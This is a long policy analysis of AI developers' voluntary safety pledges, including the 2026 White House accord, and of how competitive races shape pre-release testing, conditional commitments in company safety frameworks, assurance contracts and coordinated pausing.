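The accord does not require a company to test a model before releasing it or to release it in stages, so a developer could satisfy all four layers and still give a new model to every customer the day it finished training. A company would normally learn something about a model before launch by monitoring it during training, but the four layers do not specify any test, or any result that would delay a release. The outside auditor assesses the company's controls rather than each new model before its release.

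On testing, the accord is therefore weaker than the two pledges before it, although the models of 2026 are far more capable.

| Pledge | Testing before release | Staged release | Duty to withhold a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment practices, 2022 | Recommends evaluation, with no timing | No | No |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Yes, in-house and by outsiders, for models beyond the frontier | No | No |
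| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes, an assessment of risks | No | Yes, above a threshold the company sets |
| White House accord, 2026 | Not explicitly | No | No |

It does go further on governance than the earlier texts, none of which gave a board committee the job of following up on auditors' findings. A committee with real independence might delay a launch that management wanted.

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the lunch at which the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg wrote the draft and circulated it beforehand, and that Huang helped gather support. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed in 2023 and at Seoul, and a company may decline a document because a competitor wrote it. Their refusal is therefore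 not necessarily the bad sign it was in the calculation above, where signing required almost nothing of anyone. Still, two large sellers of AI services have made no promise under the accord that the others can rely on.

The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

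At first there were no deadlines either. The companies agreed some on December 3, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
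| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check that the company is complying |

The White House's list of companies names SpaceX where the September reports had named xAI, another of Musk's companies.

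These dates make it easier to tell when a company has broken the accord, which makes the accord more useful to its rivals. Anyone will be able to ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor, but the companies have set no date for finishing an audit. The promise about the board committee is even weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January.

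### Whether signing changed conduct

The most direct test of whether the pledges changed companies' conduct would compare signatories before and after they signed, alongside similar companies that never did. Nobody has done this for the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues scored the signatories once, and they recommend that companies making such promises in future report what they did as a result, partly to clarify whether their conduct changed.

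The limited evidence suggests that the 2023 commitments mostly described what companies, at least the leading ones, were already doing. OpenAI had recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before the signing, so the commitments had little to do with its perfect score on red-teaming at the end of 2024. The first seven signatories averaged 69% on the whole rubric and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, though both groups had had more than 15 months to comply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better, which would make sense, since that group had spent the summer negotiating the text with the White House.

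The companies' scores divide even more cleanly by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Its six members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The Forum publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies comply, so membership may have improved their conduct. But the four companies that founded it were already interested in safety, and all six members are large enough to pay for safety staff.

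There is stronger evidence that the Seoul pledge changed what companies did. Before the summit, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks, Google DeepMind just days earlier. Eighteen months later, 12 companies had. Companies had promised a specific document by a specific date, so a failure to deliver was easy to see, and the nine newcomers included companies such as Meta and xAI that had shown little sign of writing one. Some may have acted partly to prepare for legal duties, since Stelling and colleagues point out that new laws increasingly build these frameworks into their reporting requirements.

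Writing a framework takes staff time but doesn't delay a launch. Signatories have been much less reliable in keeping promises that could cause delays. Three of the four Bletchley companies were slow to let government testers in, and Google gave the UK's institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public. The promise to withhold a dangerous model is the hardest to assess. Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the general public looks like what the Seoul text describes, but Anthropic already had its own policy on dangerous models before Seoul and might well have made the same decision without signing.

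The pledges also do not explain most of the caution that developers have shown in 2026. OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra that autumn, although the accord it had just signed does not require testing before release. It released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners because the US government asked it to, and no pledge has required a staged release. A developer that stages a launch today has seen rivals do the same, but none of them has promised to do it again.

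## How competition weakens the practices

The public pledges leave staged release and the length of tests up to each company, so a developer can cut back on both without breaking its pledge. According to the race argument, competition will push it to do so, even if every company is worried about the risks.

### The race argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A developer gains a great deal by being first.
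2. Precautions take time.
3. Rivals are close enough behind to overtake a developer that waits.
4. Much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people outside the company that released it.

If all four are true, a developer that adds a week of testing risks its lead for a benefit that goes largely to others. It will therefore stop adding weeks sooner than it would if its rivals had to add them too. The argument implies that developers will test less than they would if they all decided together, not that they will skip testing altogether.

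The financial pressures on AI developers reward good models more clearly than early ones, though being first seems profitable because so much money now depends on it. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of trillions of dollars, which they will have to justify with better and better models. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and the leading developers need to outpace competitors to earn a profit on it. They also have to stop customers from switching to open-weight models, which can be cheaper to run. Even so, a company that launched a better product a month after its rival might satisfy its investors just as well.

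Cases such as SecureBio's 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra show how long tests take. Racing may also do harm that is harder to see. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is mainly about rivalry between the United States and China, argues that a race would divert resources from safety research and encourage secrecy. Secrecy would also keep developers from seeing one another's tests.

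Amodei estimated in November 2026 that American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A developer with a two-month lead would lose about a third of it by testing for three weeks if its rival did no testing.

Experts broadly agree that the harm falls largely on people other than the developers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, showing them one another's reasons between rounds. The experts judged users and the general public most exposed to harm from AI, and developers and governments most responsible for preventing it.

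One of the 24 risks was competition that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Assuming no new precautions, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by late 2030. These figures are averages of opinions, and most of the experts presumably already knew the argument about competition, so the figures aren't independent evidence for it.

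### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the argument into a formal model. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

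A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

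s = μ / (e·n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, and μ and e both equal to 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams minded losing only half as much, they would take every precaution.

Surprisingly, the race in the model becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, there is no risk of disaster if the teams know nothing about capabilities. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. In the last case, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, because if it took more, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake.

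OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published measurements of how capable their AI systems are, partly to make restraint easier. In this model, publishing them could make restraint harder if they show that the two companies have similar capabilities. The case for common knowledge in a stag hunt is different because a developer there needs to know whether its rivals are taking precautions, not how capable they are.

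Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the dangerous outcome gradually, each cutting its safety slightly in response to the others until nobody gains by cutting further. However, their model assumes a single race in which the winner takes everything, whereas frontier developers release several models a year into a shared market.

### Three developers and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which arriving early helps a company but doesn't settle who leads. Three developers each divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research, and research on more capable models. Gan follows them through a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

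The danger grows with the models' capability and with how fast a developer advances, and shrinks as safety knowledge builds up, which takes time. A catastrophe at any of the three companies ruins all three.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
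| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the one that would give the three companies the highest joint payoff, not counting harm to anyone else. Even in purely selfish terms, the companies would do better if they all went much more slowly.

They race anyway because of how each one values a month of delay. A month costs the companies 0.25% of their payoff under the common rule, since later profits are worth less than earlier ones. For a company deciding alone, the month also worsens its chance of winning the market, which costs another 2.5%. And because it bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, it won't accept the delay unless the danger falls by three times its total cost of 2.75%. In Gan's notation, the required reduction in cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) is

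N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough. A racing developer therefore turns down delays that would be well worth taking if everyone took them.

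The prize for speed and the harm to others reinforce each other. The chance of catastrophe falls to 12% without the prize, and to 33% if the prize remains but each company has to count all of the danger it adds. As in the older model, the chance rises with more competitors, from 53% with two developers to 81% with four.

Gan also finds that developers would slow to the common pace if they all published their research findings immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. This is consistent with the earlier result that a company may race harder when it learns how capable its rival is, since a company that also received all of its rival's discoveries would have no reason to race. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, so part of the race would remain.

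Gan then asks what happens if one developer holds back alone.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share in response | Catastrophe if one holds back | Catastrophe if all three do | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals respond by slowing down a little, although Gan shows that they might speed up if the prize were smaller. The fall from 75% to 57% is substantial, so restraint by one company does some good in this model. But by Gan's formulas, it reduces that company's chance of winning the market from one in three to about 1%.

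All these numbers depend on illustrative inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing developers put half their computing into capability research, then set the value of a head start so that they would choose that share. The racing speed is therefore an assumption, and the model estimates only how much a common rule would slow developers who raced that fast. When Gan lowers the danger at full speed to 25%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. If the danger at full speed were below about 12%, the companies would put at least half their computing into capability research even if speed won them no customers.

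The model also describes the speed of research and doesn't include testing a finished AI system or releasing it in stages. A developer can train its next system while it tests the last one, so a week of testing probably reduces its lead less than a week without research.

One of Gan's variations resembles compulsory testing more closely. Every developer must spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, but the racing companies put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. With a common limit on research as well, it would be about 4%. If companies respond to compulsory tests by hurrying everything else in the same way, the tests will reduce the danger by less than their designers expect.

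A common rule could set a minimum time for testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal waiting period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The period would begin when a developer files a fingerprint of a new model's weights with an auditor. Until it ended, the developer could use the model only for safety testing, even internally. A developer would therefore gain nothing by rushing its tests. The rule wouldn't guarantee the quality of the testing, though, because a developer could still waste the days.

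### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han studied how people behave in a simple race by pairing participants recruited online, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5, and the unsafe choice also paid more immediately, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

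The player in front at the end won 100 points, far more than the 0.6 to 2.4 points available in each round. But after winning, that player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds under the 60% cap had a 30% chance of a setback.

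Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main hypotheses: that participants would be more careful under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither. The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first participants behaved differently than the model predicted.

The more interesting results come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, in which the researchers looked for patterns they hadn't committed to testing. If a player's rival had chosen unsafe development in the previous round, the player's own odds of choosing it were about 1.8 times as high. At those odds, a 50% chance of choosing it would become about 65%. The type of regression the researchers had registered in advance gave a smaller increase, of about 1.3 times, which narrowly missed the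 usual standard of statistical significance.

The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which the paper's title refers to, is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development. This result was just statistically significant when the analysis accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048), but not when it didn't (p = 0.11).

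The experiment can't show that competition makes people reckless, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group developing the same technology alone. Players could also see their rival's earnings, so some may have copied an unsafe choice because they saw it earn more, rather than because they feared losing. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment leaves out the harm to others that makes the race argument most worrying.

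Copying can also spread caution. Players were more likely to switch to safe development after a rival had played safe, and a testing norm depends on this kind of behaviour. Unlike developers, the players in this experiment could not discuss their choices or make promises.

### Shorter tests and lower standards

The best evidence that competition has shortened testing at an AI company is a *Financial Times* investigation of OpenAI from April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a later and more capable model. The newspaper's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), another summary of the investigation, reports that the newspaper had eight sources and that the tests had also become less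 thorough.

The sources were anonymous, and better tools may explain some of the difference. Still, the sources also gave a motive for the change, and it is the one the race argument predicts.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's delays to GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened safeguards suggest that testing times have not kept falling since then. But SecureBio was only one tester, and a delay to strengthen safeguards doesn't necessarily mean longer testing. Outsiders could track the trend properly if each system card gave the start and end dates of testing.

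A developer can also save time by changing its standards. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI revised the framework in the same month as the newspaper's investigation and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A shorter list of risks means less to test before a launch. However, a company could have good reasons to handle a risk by other means, so this change doesn't by itself point to competition. The escape clause in the same revision does point to competition, because it lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a rival's conduct.

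Standards can also slip without anyone deciding to lower them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from research on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. As launches fell behind schedule, the burden of proof shifted until the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

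The other main example involves commercial rivalry directly. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing chose to modify its old 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Larger engines changed the plane's handling, so Boeing added software to compensate and gave that software more and more control during development. Boeing assessed each change as acceptable. The software then contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

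Barkett and colleagues think AI developers are drifting in a similar way, because each model released without a disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next one. If they are right, a company could complete every test in its safety framework while caring less and less about the results.

The comparison explains how standards could slip, but it is weak evidence that they have. Barkett and colleagues chose well-documented disasters, and they acknowledge that these can't show how often such drift ends in failure. The sample doesn't include organisations that faced the same pressure and kept their standards. A more direct test would compare how one developer treated the same worrying result in successive models, and check whether a finding that once delayed a launch was later only noted in a system card.

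### The race to the top

Competition could also make developers more careful, which is the hope behind the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

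Amodei's main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

This could work well for testing, because frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them. That would mislead the other companies about what attracts staff, although it might still lead to more testing.

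Developers also have commercial reasons to be careful. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company invites outside testers to check its claims, guard against blind spots and build trust. If trust brings in customers, testing can pay for itself. Mills reports that some people favour open-weight models partly because they think these models are safer. This suggests that buyers consider safety, even if they disagree about what it requires.

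Customers mostly pay for their own safety. A bank wants to know whether a model will leak its data or make expensive mistakes. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger make a pathogen, although much pre-deployment testing is about dangers of that kind. So the market is likely to reward testing least where the harm would fall on people other than the customer. Legal liability could strengthen the incentive to test for these harms by making developers pay for them.

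The spread of safety frameworks is only limited evidence of a race to the top. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven companies followed. Imitation is the most natural explanation for only two of them, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which published theirs within nine months without any law requiring it. Even they were under growing public and political pressure. The other nine published later, after promising at Seoul to do so.

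Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic sets its example while trying to build the most capable models, so it encourages rivals to compete on capabilities as well as safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, in which case the gains in safety would not make up for the added competition on capabilities. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei accepts. If so, the race to the top doesn't require Anthropic to lead on capabilities.

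Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model is harder to reconcile with the race argument. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says the main aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the decision. Six weeks is much of a lead of a few months, and by announcing the delay, Anthropic told its rivals they had an opportunity.

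The six-week delay affects training rather than pre-release testing. Anthropic may also have felt less exposed than usual, because it announced the delay on the day OpenAI's leaders called for limits of their own. Still, a developer concerned only with winning the race would not make this sacrifice. The case for a race to the top will be much stronger if OpenAI or Google now holds back a model for a similar period without a law or an accident forcing it to. If they use the six weeks to pull ahead, Anthropic will find the next delay harder to justify to its investors.

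## Promises that depend on what rivals do

A developer that is afraid of being careful alone can make its caution depend on its rivals. It can promise to test its models

- whatever the others do (an unconditional commitment);
- if the others test too (a conditional commitment);
- until one of the others stops (a commitment with an escape clause).

Conditional commitments and escape clauses differ when a developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing. A conditional commitment lets the developer wait for evidence that its rivals test before it starts testing, while an escape clause requires it to keep testing until it has evidence that a rival has stopped.

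### A chain of three developers

One developer's unconditional promise to test can lead rivals with conditional promises to test too. Suppose Alpha will test whatever its rivals do, Beta will test if at least one rival does, and Gamma will test only if both do. Alpha tests its next model. Beta sees this and tests too, and Gamma then tests because both its rivals have.

If Alpha also waited for one rival to test, all three companies could keep their promises either by testing or by never testing. To ensure that testing happens, at least one company has to commit to it without waiting for the others, or the promises have to depend on something that can happen before any testing, such as a signature.

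Now suppose that all three are testing, but with escape clauses. Beta and Gamma will each stop if either rival stops, and Alpha will stop if both do. Gamma reads a thin system card and wrongly concludes that Alpha has skipped its tests, so Gamma stops. Beta knows that Alpha is still testing, but it stops because Gamma has. Alpha then stops because both rivals have, so Gamma's mistaken belief about Alpha comes true without anyone breaking a promise.

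Even rare mistakes of this kind can do damage. Beta and Gamma each judge two rivals at every release, which makes four judgements. If each judgement independently has a 2% chance of being a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% per release and 55% over ten releases. The developers could demand stronger evidence before they stop testing, but they would then react more slowly to a rival that really had stopped. An unconditional commitment also limits the damage. If Alpha never stopped testing, and Beta needed only one careful rival to continue, Gamma's mistake would have ended only Gamma's testing.

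### Rivals in the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks

The April 2025 escape clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires against that kind of danger, but only if

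- it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025), but its conditions are fairly strict. Gamma's suspicion about a thin system card would not meet them. The clause also covers only safeguards, so OpenAI must still run its evaluations before deploying a frontier model, whatever its rivals do.

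The duty to stay above the careless rival limits how far standards can fall, but that limit may be low. If two careful companies with this clause faced a careless one, both could lower their standards to just above its level. Players in the minimum-effort experiments similarly drifted towards the lowest choice.

OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The group can also take rivals into account without using the escape clause or meeting its three conditions, because the factors it routinely weighs before a deployment include the baseline risk from other companies' models.

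This wording may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework because Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI had said in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold. When OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra had reached the threshold, it was still linking to its announcement of the 2025 version.

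Google DeepMind treats rivals' conduct as one factor among several. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, says that some of the company's precautions would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When a model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google may release it after judging the remaining risk acceptable, and may consider how capable and how well protected other public models are when making that judgement. If they are just as capable and have few protections, Google reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. Google can also consider its security against theft of the weights adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

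This is reasonable for one company considered alone. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use the least protected model that is good enough, so a second poorly protected model may change little. But every company can make the same argument, and once two such models are on sale, each developer can cite the other's as a reason to leave its own poorly protected.

Google's list of factors to consider when releasing models that could automate AI research doesn't include rivals' models. This makes sense, because a dangerous model inside one company doesn't become safer because another company has one too.

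Google's rules for accepting risk don't require it to confirm a rival's lapse, announce that it has relied on one, or stay ahead of the rival. The newsletter frontierrisk concludes in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Outsiders may never learn that a competitor's weak safeguards helped justify a release.

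Like OpenAI, Google promises to assess each new frontier model before its first external deployment regardless of what rivals do, with an exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Both companies are more guarded about what they will do with the results, which is also where they could lose the most by waiting when their rivals don't.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

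Anthropic used to make the clearest unconditional commitment of the three. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

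On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. For example, for models that could help to create new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more uses, but it recommends that every developer go much further and show that even a well-funded team could not reliably jailbreak the model or steal its weights.

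Three other commitments in Anthropic's policy depend on what competitors do. Two of them cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had amended the policy four times by July 8, 2026, without changing any of the three commitments.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
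|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay until it does |
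| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead ends if a rival catches up, and its promise to match careful competitors doesn't take effect if even one competitor is careless. Neither promise therefore requires Anthropic to wait when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners will be strongest, according to the race argument. This could easily happen. Amodei himself thinks American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

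Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. When it can't tell, none of the three commitments clearly requires a delay. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps its safeguards in place until it has confirmed a rival's lapse.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company paused while the others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

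Gan's model gives this argument some support, because in it a developer that held back alone did some good but gave up almost all its chance of winning the market. But the argument fits long pauses better than short ones, because a company that waits six weeks doesn't normally lose its ability to do research.

Anthropic also acted on a forecast. It said the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. In the example, Alpha could have corrected Gamma's mistake by publishing better evidence, because the mistake was about something Alpha had already done. But rivals can't easily disprove a prediction that they will be careless later.

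Still, admitting the problem early had some merit. If Anthropic no longer expected to keep the old promise once it became burdensome, leaving it in place would have misled anyone who relied on it, including rivals deciding how careful to be.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders think Anthropic simply broke its word. Some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Others ask why another developer should make a promise that Anthropic could not. The *Wall Street Journal* attributed the change to competitive pressure, an explanation Mowshowitz considers oversimplified but not wrong.

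In its defence, Anthropic had always called the policy a living document and published the new version openly, so the change looks like a revision of a policy it had adopted on its own. But the promise to pause mattered mainly if pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it before that situation arose. Employees who joined because of the promise, or officials who trusted the company because of it, have a fair complaint even if Anthropic followed its own procedure for amendments.

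The criticism grew on November 18, 2026, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

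Such public blame is one sign of a social norm, although here it came mainly from outsiders, not competitors. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should have done. The blame may also backfire by discouraging companies from making such promises. A developer that has never promised to pause has no promise to drop, and its lawyers may advise it not to make one.

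In an April revision, Anthropic made clear that it could pause even when its policy didn't require it. By July the policy also said the company would "strongly consider" doing so. Rivals can't rely on that statement, but Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run in November suggests that it has some meaning.

OpenAI had shown similar restraint three months earlier. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI was pausing some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Nick Moës, who heads the nonprofit The Future Society, argued that OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down while its rivals did not (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*). He thinks a pause can last only if it covers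 the whole industry.

OpenAI's pause was consistent with its framework, which requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level. The escape clause would have been little use to OpenAI, because it would have had to confirm that Anthropic's safeguards were weaker, and Anthropic's refusal to pause didn't prove that. Each company has now held back once while the other was free to continue. The frameworks are a better guide to the minimum a developer has promised than to what it will do.

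### Contracts that bind only once enough companies sign

An assurance contract removes the danger of being the only one to keep a promise. Each party agrees to act only if enough others sign by a deadline. Crowdfunding sites use the same idea when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

With the stag-hunt payoffs used earlier, a developer that tests alone gets 2 points, but one that signs alone gets 4, the same as if it hadn't signed, because it doesn't have to test. If both developers sign and test, each gets 10. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, and the trust threshold for signing is zero.

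Developers have reason to sign the contract even in the prisoner's dilemma. If one refuses, its rival is also free to skip testing, and both get 4 points. But once the contract takes effect, each developer could raise its payoff from 10 points to 12 by secretly skipping its tests while its rival tests. In a stag hunt, a developer that trusts the others to comply has no such temptation. An assurance contract can therefore start cooperation in either game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it needs penalties to sustain that cooperation.

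A developer might still not bother to sign if it expects the contract to fail. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed that the organiser of such a contract pay the signatories if too few people join. Even a signatory that expected failure would then gain by signing, and if everyone signed for that reason, the organiser would pay nothing.

The harder choice is how many companies must sign before the contract takes effect. Suppose there are five developers, each 90% likely to sign, independently of the others. A contract that needs all five has a 59% chance of taking effect, while one that needs at least four has a 92% chance. Requiring everyone gives each company a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needed ratification by 44 named states, and a few holdouts kept it from taking effect for decades. But a lower requirement lets one company stay out and still benefit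 from the others' caution. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that was confident the other four would sign would refuse to sign itself.

Counting signatures also gives every company equal weight. Four of the five signatures would achieve little if the fifth developer had the strongest model, or if a company outside the five was about to publish open weights of similar quality. A sensible contract would name the companies whose signatures are essential and specify what happens when a new company catches up.

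Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors depends on whether Anthropic finds the evidence of their care strong enough. The condition of an assurance contract is much easier to check, because anyone can count signatures. After the contract takes effect, however, the signatories still have to find out whether the others are really testing.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose a scheme in which one company's test result obliges all the others to stop. It has five steps:

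1. Developers or auditors evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses work on that model and on similar ones.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer, perhaps with outside help, contains the model, finds out what went wrong and adds safeguards.
5. The developers resume only when they have reached a safety threshold, which may be higher than the threshold for pausing.

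The pause covers training, deployment and the publication of related research. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use, which they can't do if they have released the weights.

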